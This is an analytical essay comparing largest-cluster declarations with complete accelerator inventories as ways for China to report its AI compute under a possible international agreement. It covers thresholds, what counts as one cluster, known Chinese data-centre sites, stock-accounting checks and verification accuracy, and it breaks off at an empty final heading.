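# Largest-cluster declarations and complete compute inventories for Chinese AI

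## The two standards and the terms they use

In a compute declaration, one government tells others what hardware it holds for artificial intelligence ("compute" means computing power). Researchers have proposed such declarations because building the most capable AI systems takes very large computing jobs, which run on expensive, specialised chips from a handful of manufacturers. As of December 2026, no agreement between the United States and China covers compute, though the two governments have agreed on other AI matters. Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, that they agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents. In November, their presidents agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent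 says* (2026).

Proposals for an agreement differ over how much a state should have to report. China could declare only the few installations large enough to train a leading model, or it could account for every AI chip it controls. The choice affects what secrets China gives up, how accurate its figures have to be, and which kinds of cheating another government might catch.

### Accelerators, clusters and training

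An accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend 910C, is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, which mostly consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Ordinary processors and gaming cards can do the same arithmetic more slowly, and most proposals leave them out. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) restricts its analysis of enforcement to accelerators. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superhuman AI, also considers most other chips too weak to need monitoring for now. MIRI's *Summary* of its verification work adds that states will have to change which chips they monitor as algorithms improve.

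Training is the process that produces a model. A computer runs batches of text or other data through the model, measures the errors, slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers, and repeats the cycle many times. A single accelerator has too little memory to hold a leading model and would take centuries to do the arithmetic, so developers split the work across many accelerators. Each one handles part of the data or part of the model, and they exchange results at every step before starting the next. Slow links leave expensive accelerators idle, so developers usually put them close together and connect them with very fast cables. A cluster is a set of accelerators networked closely enough to work on one training run. A data centre is a building for computing equipment, and it may hold several clusters or none.

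Serving a finished model to users (inference) puts much less load on the network. A small group of chips can hold one copy of the model, and each copy handles requests independently, so a company can spread the copies across many sites.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe frontier development as using thousands of high-end chips for several months, and note that the leading projects were already approaching hundreds of thousands by early 2025. Their definition of a large cluster is wider than the usual one because it includes chips spread over many locations, provided that one organisation controls them. A reason to include dispersed chips is MIRI's warning that monitoring large data centres gives a would-be cheater an incentive to spread a training run over many small ones.

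### FLOP and FLOP/s

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication. FLOP measures how much arithmetic a job takes in total, and FLOP/s measures how fast hardware does it. (Many publications write "FLOPS" for the speed and "FLOPs" for the total, which invites misreading.) The two quantities are related as follows:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds

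An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and might achieve 40 per cent of that in a large training run. At that rate, ten thousand H100s would deliver 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the training compute of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Ten thousand H100s would finish that training in under twelve days, and one thousand would need nearly four months.

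An agreement can set its limit in FLOP or FLOP/s, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out. A FLOP limit applies to a training run, while a FLOP/s limit applies to equipment, however the owner uses it. A state declaring clusters has to use speed or a number of chips, because nobody can tell from the hardware how long a future run will last. Converting a FLOP limit into a cluster size therefore requires assuming a longest plausible run. In a hundred days at 40 per cent of peak speed, about 290 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP, and about 29,000 could perform 10^26 FLOP.

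### The H100-equivalent and its limits

Since accelerators differ widely in speed, analysts convert them to a common unit. *AI Chip Owners*, by the research group Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of the H100, then multiplies the ratio by the number of chips to get a total in H100-equivalents (H100e). A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, come to about 2.3 million H100e. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, uses the same method, and its totals for chips sold in China imply the following values.

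| Accelerator | Maker | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 |
| H800 | Nvidia | 1.00 |
| H20 | Nvidia | 0.15 |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 0.34 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 |

H100e is a misleading measure of the H20. Nvidia designed this chip for the Chinese market after the United States tightened its export controls in October 2023, reducing its arithmetic speed but keeping very fast memory. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to only about 224,000 H100e. Yet ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at serving finished models. A chip has to read the model's internal numbers from memory to produce each new piece of text, and the speed of this reading often matters more than arithmetic speed. A country with many H20s can therefore run far more copies of a model than you would expect from its H100e total.

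H100e overstates the H800, by contrast. The H800 counts as a full H100 because its arithmetic is just as fast, but Nvidia had slowed the links between chips, which training depends on, to satisfy an earlier set of export rules. The unit is also based on manufacturers' specifications, and ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese accelerators always meet theirs. H100e is a reasonable unit for a training threshold. For an inventory, it would be safer to record the model and number of chips and calculate the H100e afterwards, because nobody can work out those details from the total.

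Compute totals also depend on numerical precision. Accelerators can store each number in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8, and an H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers. Chinese official totals for AI computing power conventionally use 16-bit speed, whereas Epoch AI uses 8-bit speed and falls back on 16-bit only for chips that have no 8-bit mode. A reader of the ChinaTalk article quoted a government speech that put China's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025 (one petaFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s), without stating the precision. If the figure follows the 16-bit convention, it should be divided by the H100's 16-bit speed, which gives about 1.6 million H100e. Dividing by the 8-bit speed would wrongly give half that, 0.8 million, so any declaration form would have to specify the precision.

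### What each standard requires

Under a largest-cluster declaration, a state reports every cluster above an agreed size, called the declaration threshold, and nothing below it. The other parties' only question is whether they know of every large cluster.

Under a complete inventory, a state accounts for every accelerator in scope and gives its owner and location. The other parties ask whether every accelerator has a known location.

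Suppose the threshold is 10,000 H100e and a country has a company cluster of 60,000 H100e, a university cluster of 200 H100e, and a warehouse holding 15,000 H100e of accelerators still in their boxes. A largest-cluster declaration would list only the company's cluster. The boxed chips are not networked into a cluster, so their owner would not have to report them until they were installed. An inventory would list all three.

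Existing proposals fall between these standards. Baker and colleagues would have organisations declare large clusters and large scattered quantities of chips. They regard a registry of individual chips as helpful for verification but not strictly necessary. MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, on the grounds that many data centres never train AI and that the chip supply chain has few points to watch. A draft by Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, comes close to a full inventory. It would prohibit any concentration above 16 H100e, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside monitored facilities. This low limit makes more sense given their proposed ban on training above 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen H100s at 40 per cent of peak would need about five years to reach that total.

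Both standards cover who owns hardware and where it is. Baker and colleagues provide a separate declaration for what the chips are doing. It would be far more sensitive because it would include the models and the code that trained them. Inspectors can use a list of clusters or chips to decide where to check how chips are being used.

### Correct and complete declarations

Baker and colleagues require declarations to be "correct and complete". A declaration can be one without being the other. If a state declares three clusters of 20,000, 30,000 and 50,000 accelerators, and inspectors visit all three and count exactly those numbers, the declaration is correct. It is still incomplete if the state also runs an undeclared fourth cluster of 40,000, which inspectors will not find by checking the three declared sites, however carefully they do it. If the state instead lists all four clusters but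 understates the size of one, the list is complete but that entry is false.

Inspectors can check correctness by visiting a declared site and comparing it with the paperwork. To check completeness, they need evidence about sites that nobody has declared, which is much harder to get. Baker and colleagues observe that a state that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to be caught, so a verification system is roughly as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors examine declared clusters well but search poorly for undeclared ones, a cheating state will build an undeclared cluster.

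Completeness also means something different under each standard. A largest-cluster declaration is complete if it lists every cluster above the threshold, even if it omits ten thousand accelerators scattered among small laboratories. An inventory is complete only if it lists every chip. Another government can therefore check an inventory by adding up the accelerators that production and trade records imply China should have, subtracting those that have been scrapped, and comparing this estimate with the declared total. Any excess over the declared total is unaccounted stock. The same calculation reveals little about a largest-cluster declaration, because a large gap would be expected from the small clusters that China had no duty to report.

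Koopmanschap and Barten expect that the parties would declare most existing capacity at the start of an agreement, and that detection would be needed only to find what stays hidden. If the parties also tracked every new chip from the factory onwards, they would need to search for hidden capacity only once, at entry.

### What a declaration might be for

How much completeness an agreement needs depends on its purpose. The least demanding purpose is notice, where each side tells the other when it is about to start, or has finished, a very large training run. Baker and colleagues give an example of a public version, in which developers disclose all frontier models and the compute that went into them. An agreement could go further and require safety tests before wide release, for instance of whether a model would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. The parties would then need to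 know about every model the rule covers, and therefore about every cluster able to produce one.

A cap forbids training runs above a stated amount of compute but allows smaller ones. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and make anything larger illegal. A halt stops development altogether. It may be narrow, as when work on one model is suspended while its risks remain unmanageable, an example Baker and colleagues give. It may also be general and last for decades. Scher and colleagues have this kind of halt in mind, and their cap is a means to it.

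An omission does different harm under a notice rule than under a general halt. If China failed to give notice of a run, a new model would surprise the United States, which might lose some months of preparation. During a halt, a single hidden cluster could let its owner overtake a rival that had stopped. The size of cluster that matters also differs, from tens of thousands of accelerators for a notice rule at 10^26 FLOP to a few hundred for a cap at 10^24 FLOP.

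### China's network and the compute outside it

A Chinese declaration would naturally start with the national computing network, a state-coordinated system that links computing centres to a national platform for monitoring their capacity and scheduling work on it. The network's records would save officials some effort, but it does not include four kinds of compute. Private compute consists of clusters that companies run for themselves and do not connect to the platform. Military compute belongs to the armed forces or is used on their behalf, and its size and location are secret. Smuggled compute consists of accelerators that reached China in breach of American export controls, so their owners have good reason not to declare them. Overseas compute is located in other countries, where Chinese firms own it or rent it from cloud providers and use it over a network, which is called remote access.

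Analysts disagree on which chips to count as China's. ChinaTalk's estimate of about 2.8 million H100e includes smuggled and remotely accessed chips, while Epoch AI excludes smuggled chips and assigns rented ones to the cloud company that owns them. Negotiators would also have to decide whether an accelerator that a Chinese firm rents in Malaysia belongs on China's list, Malaysia's or both.

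## Declaring only the largest clusters

Negotiators who choose a largest-cluster declaration still have to decide how large a cluster must be before it is declared, what counts as one cluster, what its owner must report, and how inspectors will check the report. The size threshold comes first because it determines how many Chinese sites the other rules will apply to. Negotiators can derive it from the smallest training run they want to know about.

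### From a training run to a number of chips

Rearranging the formula that links FLOP to FLOP/s gives the number of chips a run needs:

chips = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds)

An H100 running at 40 per cent of its 16-bit peak performs about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), which gives the figure of 29,000 chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP. The other columns below change one or both of these assumptions.

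| Training run | 100 days, 16-bit | 100 days, 8-bit | One year, 16-bit | One year, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 1,450 | 790 | 400 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 14,500 | 7,900 | 4,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 145,000 | 72,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |

A developer who trains for a year in 8-bit needs only 4,000 chips for a run that normally takes 29,000. The 8-bit columns assume that the developer still reaches 40 per cent of peak, which is harder at the higher speed. At 20 per cent of peak, the 100-day run would take 58,000 chips rather than 29,000. The real requirement in China may be nearer 58,000 if Chinese accelerators fall short of their specifications, as ChinaTalk suspects.

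Which column to use depends on the agreement's purpose. Baker and colleagues note that frontier development tends to take multiple months, so 100 days is a fair guess at how long a run would last for a company in a commercial race. That is good enough for a notice rule, because nobody gains much by stretching a run to a year. Under a cap, a cheating state might be willing to wait a year, so the threshold would have to come from the right-hand column.

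Negotiators would also have to choose which training run to start the formula from. About 1,200 H100s could have trained DeepSeek-R1 in 100 days. A cluster of that size would have fallen well below a threshold of 29,000, although R1 was close to the best models of its time.

### Thresholds in published proposals

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four name a threshold. They are the draft by Scher and colleagues and three proposals from 2025, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues. In the table, "regulated" means that the Miotti and Aguirre proposals require a developer or owner to have a licence, and that the Scher draft has the authorities monitor the activity. The conversions to H100e use 16-bit speed.

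| Proposal | Training banned above | Training regulated above | Hardware banned above | Hardware regulated above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | none given | 16 H100e |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100e) | 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100e) |
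| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100e) | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100e) |

Miotti and Aguirre would ban the same training runs, but their hardware limits differ tenfold. At 40 per cent of peak, the largest cluster Miotti would allow needs almost eight years to perform 10^27 FLOP, while Aguirre's needs about nine and a half months. Aguirre's hardware limit would therefore delay a forbidden run without making it impractical, and his proposal would depend much more on monitoring how owners use their chips. The Scher draft has a gap at its lower end, because sixteen H100s outside any monitored facility could perform 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days, enough to break its approval rule but not its ban.

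A declaration threshold is most like the figures in the last column, which mark the point where authorities start to take an interest in hardware. All three are at or below 1,000 H100e, but they come from people who want to stop or license frontier development. A government that only wanted notice of frontier development would have no reason to set its threshold so low.

The United States had a domestic rule at the other extreme under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order told companies to report any training run above 10^26 operations, and the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. It did not specify a precision, so the cluster threshold could mean 100,000 H100s at 16-bit speed or about 50,000 at 8-bit speed. A company that trained a very large model on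 a cluster of 30,000 chips would still have had to report the model, because training runs had their own threshold, which a treaty covering only clusters would lack.

### China's largest known clusters

The best public estimates come from the research group Epoch AI, which uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate how much power a site can use, then infers how many chips it holds. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes the largest Chinese site in the group's data, a campus in Inner Mongolia run by the data-centre company VNET. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes the second largest, also in Inner Mongolia. The group's *AI data centers updates* gives figures for two more sites, and its *Alibaba Zhangbei* covers a fifth, in Hebei province. "IT power" is the electricity available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling.

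| Site | H100e | IT power | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 123,000 | 221 MW | Ascend 910C |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 170 MW | Ascend 910C and 910B |
| Huawei Wuhu | 53,000 | 197 MW | H20 and three Ascend models |
| Envision Galaxy Ulanqab | 48,000 | 118 MW | not given |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 32,000 | 169 MW | H20 |

These are small by American standards. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2, the largest site in the world by computing capacity, at 1,475,000 H100e, twelve times the VNET campus. But they are large compared with what was needed to train the models that made Chinese developers famous. If its owner connected all of it into one cluster, the VNET campus could perform about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 40 per cent of peak, a hundred times the training compute of DeepSeek-R1.

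The power figures are more certain than the H100e figures. In early November 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Wuhu from 97,000 H100e to 53,000 while lowering its power estimate by only 2 megawatts. The analysts had assumed the site held about 100,000 Ascend 910Cs, but they now think nearly half of its chips are H20s, which use a lot of electricity for little arithmetic. Horinger likewise has two and a half times as many H100e as Zhangbei, with almost identical power.

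Some other clusters are known only from news reports. Xinhua's *China activates its largest scientific intelligent computing cluster* (2026) describes a node of the national supercomputing network in Zhengzhou that grew from 30,000 to 60,000 domestic accelerators between February and April. Xinhua did not name the chip, but the node comes to 20,000 H100e if the chip is about as fast as an Ascend 910B, or 46,000 if it matches a 910C. The model developer Z.ai has switched on part of a one-gigawatt site and has several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each, according to a Bloomberg source quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips*. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim. Joshi (2026),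 in *Alibaba and China Telecom Launch Data Center with 10,000 Zhenwu AI Chips*, reports a new 10,000-chip site in southern China for training and serving models.

### What counts as one cluster

The parties could define a cluster by building, campus, network or owner, and their choice can determine whether the same hardware falls above or below a threshold. This choice matters for the Chinese sites at a threshold of 29,000 H100e.

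Counting by building would remove Zhangbei from the list, because its 32,000 H100e are spread over six buildings. At Horinger, only one of the three working buildings would qualify, with about 40,000 H100e. The other two have 19,000 and 22,000. One of VNET's buildings, with roughly 29,000, is right at the threshold. A developer could avoid declaring by building smaller halls and connecting them with cables.

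Counting by campus closes that loophole, and foreign governments can see a campus from above. Epoch AI counts this way, grouping buildings that stand near one another, usually within 10 kilometres, and share a hardware owner or a facility operator. It does not require the buildings to be networked together, so a campus total is the most that one training run could use on the site, and the real figure may be much lower. For example, Enerdata's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI data centre in Inner Mongolia (China)* (2026) reports that the first phase of the Envision campus, at 120 megawatts, has gone to two Chinese technology companies. If they split it equally, each has about 24,000 H100e, and neither has a cluster above the threshold.

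Defining a cluster by its network fits training best, since a run can use only the chips that its developer has connected. The 2023 American order took this approach, counting machines in a single data centre with links faster than 100 gigabits per second. But cables don't show up in satellite images, and an owner can unplug them before an inspection and reconnect them afterwards.

Baker and colleagues chose their ownership definition to cover large, scattered collections of chips that serve models to users. If Huawei controls the chips at both Horinger and Wuhu, the two sites would form a single entry of 134,000 H100e under this definition. Another building at Horinger, which Epoch AI expects to open around 22 December 2026, would raise the total to about 157,000, above even the threshold for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. But ownership is hard to establish. Epoch AI listed VNET as the owner of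 the chips on VNET's campus until 30 October, when it changed the entry to ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok, and marked it as speculative. An ownership rule also requires much of the work that a largest-cluster declaration is supposed to avoid, because a company with chips in forty places has to count all of them to know whether it exceeds the threshold.

The campus is probably the most practical trigger for a declaration, since both sides can see it. The entry could then state which buildings share a network and which companies use them. Owners with large scattered holdings would need a separate rule.

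### What an entry would contain

A declaration for the VNET campus would give its location, its operator (VNET), the owner and the user of the chips (possibly ByteDance for both), the IT power of 221 megawatts, and the model and number of chips. Epoch AI's estimate implies roughly 160,000 Ascend 910Cs. Foreign analysts already have the location and a decent estimate of the power, so the declaration would mainly reveal the chip count, the chip model and the customer. These are sensitive because they show which companies received Huawei's best accelerators and how many.

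Power is worth reporting even though outsiders can estimate it, because inspectors can use it to check the chip count. The VNET figures imply about 1.4 kilowatts of IT power per accelerator, and Horinger's about 1.5. If an operator declared 80,000 Ascend 910Cs on a campus with VNET's power supply, inspectors would find nearly 3 kilowatts for each chip and would ask what else was in the building. Operators would need to know which measure of power to report, because by Epoch AI's figures a whole facility needs 20 to 50 per cent more than the IT power, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity.

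Inspectors cannot identify the chip model from power alone, as Zhangbei and Horinger show. An operator could declare a hall full of 910Cs as a larger number of H20s, report the true power, and cut the hall's apparent H100e by more than half. To detect this, inspectors would have to open some of the racks and read the chip labels. If one rack in ten held a different model from the one declared, a random sample of 30 racks would include at least one such rack about 96 per cent of the time. Inspectors would not need access to the AI models, data or code running on the chips.

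The parties also need to agree how often to report. Epoch AI estimates that the VNET campus had one working building and 21,000 H100e through October 2025, then reached 94,000 on 1 November and 123,000 on 1 December. With a threshold of 29,000, an annual declaration dated 31 October would have left the campus out, and the next declaration would have come a year after it passed the threshold. Advance notice would solve this and should not be difficult to give, because the first buildings on the campus took about a year from land clearing to operation, including an assumed three months to install equipment once the structure was complete.

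### How many sites China would declare

The known sites, counted by campus, give a minimum length for China's list. Dividing ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100e by the threshold gives a rough maximum, which would be reached only if every Chinese chip were in a cluster exactly at the threshold.

| Threshold | Run it corresponds to | Known Chinese sites | Arithmetical maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
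| 145,000 H100e | 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days | 0 | 19 |
| 100,000 H100e | 10^26 FLOP in 29 days | 1 | 28 |
| 29,000 H100e | 10^26 FLOP in 100 days | 5 to 8 | 96 |
| 2,900 H100e | 10^25 FLOP in 100 days | about 10 | 965 |

The range at the 29,000 threshold depends on Zhengzhou, Meituan and Z.ai. Meituan's cluster may be at a site already on the list. If the chips at Z.ai's site are like those at Horinger, the site would qualify with only about 60 megawatts in use, which is 6 per cent of its planned power.

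The true numbers must be higher than the known ones. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the database's coverage at 44 per cent of the world's AI compute in September 2026, but the five Chinese sites add up to 337,000 H100e, only 12 per cent of ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million for China. Some of the rest is in other countries, since ChinaTalk includes chips that Chinese firms use remotely. If half of the total is in Chinese clusters above 29,000 H100e, and these have the same average size as the five known sites, China would declare about twenty clusters. If another quarter is in clusters averaging 7,000 H100e, a threshold of 2,900 would add a hundred more. These shares are guesses, but they suggest that a small inspectorate could visit every declared cluster each year at the higher threshold and would struggle to do so at the lower one.

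A reciprocal agreement with a threshold of 145,000 H100e would be lopsided. The United States would declare at least seven sites and China, judging from public sources, none. China might like those terms, but Congress probably would not. The imbalance would not end soon if the parties tied the threshold to the world's largest training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that, on current trends, the largest run two years later could use 2.5 million H100e. By comparison, the VNET campus should reach 388,000 in the third quarter of 2027, and Horinger 141,000 in early 2028.

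A threshold stated in FLOP/s would also need to specify a numerical precision. At 16-bit speed, only the VNET campus exceeds 10^20 FLOP/s. At 8-bit speed, Horinger and Wuhu do too. The 2023 American order did not specify a precision, so the Chinese list could have had one entry or three, depending on how the order was interpreted.

### Why stop at the largest clusters

Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the research institute RAND, limit their verification scheme to uses of thousands of high-end chips over multiple months. They argue that frontier development and mass deployment carry risks that smaller projects do not, and that projects of this size are few and expensive enough to oversee. A much lower threshold would require inspecting ordinary computing centres and eventually consumer hardware. It would also require finer measurements, because verification often relies on random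 samples and approximations, and a small violation can be indistinguishable from statistical error. A much higher threshold might exclude models that are close to the frontier and still dangerous, though they suggest that one of hundreds of thousands of chips may be practical. For China in 2026, that threshold would produce an empty or nearly empty list.

Supporters of declaring only the largest clusters also see the narrow scope as protection against governments that might abuse verification. This argument has some force in China, where a registry of every accelerator would give the state a detailed picture of each university and start-up. Beijing would learn almost nothing new from a declaration of twenty campuses, which would also reveal little to Washington about the rest of the Chinese economy.

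A short list is also easier for the United States to check. Sites this large are hard to miss in satellite images unless they have been hidden. American analysts could compare China's list with their own before any inspections, then use inspections to resolve the differences. Wuhu would be an obvious place to start because one visit could settle whether it has 53,000 or 97,000 H100e.

### Chips below the line

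If China declared only the five known sites, the declaration would omit about 2.5 million H100e of ChinaTalk's estimate, enough for 85 clusters of 29,000 H100e each. The declaration would look the same whether the omission was entirely legal, with the chips in university laboratories, city computing centres, warehouses and foreign data centres, or concealed a cluster larger than VNET's.

Scher and colleagues reject plans that leave existing chips unlocated because they think the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however large the monitored share. They also expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips, which could undermine the agreement even if both were honest. This objection seems decisive to me for a decades-long halt. It matters much less for a notice rule, because small clusters cannot produce the models in question unless someone pools them.

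A state can also quickly turn undeclared chips into a cluster large enough to require declaration. If three months is enough to equip a finished building, a state with accelerators in storage and an empty hall could go from having nothing to report to having a frontier-scale cluster between two quarterly declarations. Advance notice of construction would alert the other side to the hall, but without knowing about the chips, it could not estimate how soon the hall might be filled.

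Running finished models requires even fewer chips in one place. Baker and colleagues admit that deployment may not need to be large to be dangerous, and call this a downside of their scope. The declaration could miss most of China's H20 serving capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Zhangbei and Wuhu together have about 300,000 H20s. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million, so about 1.2 million are elsewhere and could serve models from hundreds of sites that are each too small to report.

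Developers can also change a model's abilities after its main training with a further round that uses far less compute. The Scher draft bans such rounds above 10^23 FLOP, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. By the same formula that gives 29,000 chips for a frontier run, 29 H100s could reach that limit in 100 days.

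## Counting every accelerator

A complete inventory would also list the chips below the threshold, and other governments could check it with an account like a shopkeeper's stock book:

expected stock = opening stock + domestic production + legal imports + smuggled imports − exports − scrapped chips

unaccounted stock = expected stock − declared stock

Suppose China begins a year with 1,000,000 accelerators of one model. During the year its factories make 300,000 more, its companies buy 50,000 legally and 20,000 from smugglers, exporters send 10,000 abroad, and owners scrap 40,000. China should end the year with 1,320,000. If it declares only 1,290,000, then 30,000 chips are unaccounted for. They might be in a hidden cluster or a forgotten warehouse, or they might not exist because one of the six figures behind the expected total was wrong.

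The first balance is the hardest because nobody has counted China's accelerators before, so analysts would have to reconstruct the opening stock from years of production and trade. After that, each verified count becomes the next year's opening stock, and analysts need to check only that year's flows. But if China hides a chip from the first count and the reconstruction also misses it, the chip will never appear as a gap in a later count.

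### The records behind each term

| Term | Main records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | Last verified count, or past production and sales | Poor records for early purchases |
| Domestic production | Foundry, memory and packaging output; designers' sales ledgers | Undeclared factories, understated yields |
| Legal imports | Nvidia's and AMD's sales ledgers; customs data | Resale through distributors |
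| Smuggled imports | Court cases, seizures, stock missing from sellers | No reliable books |
| Exports | Customs data, the receiving country's register | Chips shipped inside servers |
| Scrapped chips | Destruction certificates | Chips that failed before certificates existed |
| Declared stock | Register of serial numbers, inspectors' counts | Entries for chips that are somewhere else |

The MIRI draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, already contains many of the rules for a complete inventory. Each state would register the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of its chips, and how they are connected. States would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials had certified its destruction, and nobody could salvage or resell its parts without permission. Inspectors would monitor new chips,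 starting in the factories that make the processors and memory, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop producing AI chips.

For chips already in use, Scher and colleagues would collect several years of sales records from chip makers, distributors and server companies such as Dell and Lenovo. They reason that even a secret government programme probably bought its chips through a channel that left some record. They also considered registering loose chips below their 16-H100e limit, but decided against it because they expected few to remain once the clusters were registered.

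Inspectors would also have to confirm that the declared chips are at the declared sites. A state could hide a cluster and still appear to account for all its chips by listing the hidden ones at another site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier MIRI report, proposes sending inspectors to look for a random sample of the registered chips. If 1.6 per cent of the entries were false, a sample of 200 chips would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one false entry. The inspectors would have to choose the sample themselves, arrive before anyone could move hardware between sites, and read the chips' serial numbers.

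### What public estimates add up to

In April 2026, ChinaTalk published an estimate that adds up every chip Chinese organisations are likely to have bought, smuggled, made or rented.

| Source | H100e | 90 per cent range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sales estimates for each Nvidia and AMD model |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | Simulation based on reported cases |
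| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | Unit estimates for each chip designer |
| Used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | Simulation based on overseas projects |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

The first three rows add up to about 1.8 million H100e inside China. The remotely used chips would be counted in the inventories of the countries that host them.

ChinaTalk's unit figures imply about 2.0 million legally imported chips, three quarters of them H20s, and 2.4 million Chinese chips. A register would therefore need about 4.4 million entries, excluding smuggled chips. The count begins with the A100, which Nvidia released in 2020, and does not subtract exported or burnt-out chips. It also leaves out pending orders for Nvidia's H200, and its figures for several small designers stop in mid-2025.

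A companion article reached the same total by estimating how much work China's AI industry does. The two authors compared results only after finishing. ChinaTalk estimated that serving models to users keeps 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. If such chips are busy 55 per cent of the time, the industry needs 431,000 H100e for this work. Another 128,000 for training brings the minimum to about 558,000. The author then assumed that only 20 per cent of China's chips are in use at any moment, and divided 558,000 by 0.2 to get 2.8 million. Assuming 10 per cent would give 5.6 million, and 30 per cent would give 1.9 million.

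That last step appears to count idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes chips that are waiting for requests or sitting between training runs, but the 20 per cent also allows for idle chips. By the article's figures, an average of about 271,000 H100e are at work over a year. Dividing that by 0.2 gives less than 1.4 million, about half the published total. The match between the two articles is therefore weak evidence that 2.8 million is right. A demand estimate would also be little use for finding a hidden cluster, because outsiders could not see the cluster's work.

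Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, or roughly 1 million H100e. The figure excludes smuggled chips, rented chips, and chips from makers other than Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. ChinaTalk's numbers for the same categories add up to 1.16 million, which is fairly close, but the two estimates are not independent because ChinaTalk took its figures for Nvidia and Huawei chips from Epoch AI. Smuggled chips and the output of China's smaller designers account for most of the gap between Epoch AI's 1 million and ChinaTalk's 1.8 million.

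### How accurate the account would have to be

A cluster of 29,000 H100e, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, is 1.6 per cent of the 1.8 million H100e inside China. No account of millions of chips will balance exactly, so inspectors would have to decide how large a gap justifies an accusation. To catch a missing cluster of this size 95 times in 100, and accuse an honest China no more than 5 times in 100, they would need a standard error of at most 29,000 ÷ 3.3, or about 8,800 H100e. ChinaTalk gives 90 per cent ranges, and in that form the limit is plus or minus 14,500 H100e, or 0.8 per cent of the stock.

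Public estimates are nowhere near that. ChinaTalk's range for legal imports extends about 88,000 H100e either side of its midpoint, and its range for domestic production about 270,000. If the two errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(88,000² + 270,000²) ≈ 284,000 H100e

This uncertainty equals about ten clusters of 29,000 H100e, or twenty times the permissible error. Including smuggled chips raises it to about 640,000 H100e, or 22 clusters. China could leave several frontier-scale clusters out of its inventory, and American analysts working from public data would have no grounds to object.

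The stock in China is also growing. Huawei alone may add 880,000 H100e in 2026, which would bring the total to about 2.7 million and reduce the same cluster's share to 1.1 per cent. A cap at 10^24 FLOP would be much harder to verify, because 290 H100s could break it in 100 days, and they make up less than 0.02 per cent of the stock. Subtracting totals could not reveal so few chips, so inspectors would have to trace individual chips by serial number.

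### What company books would add

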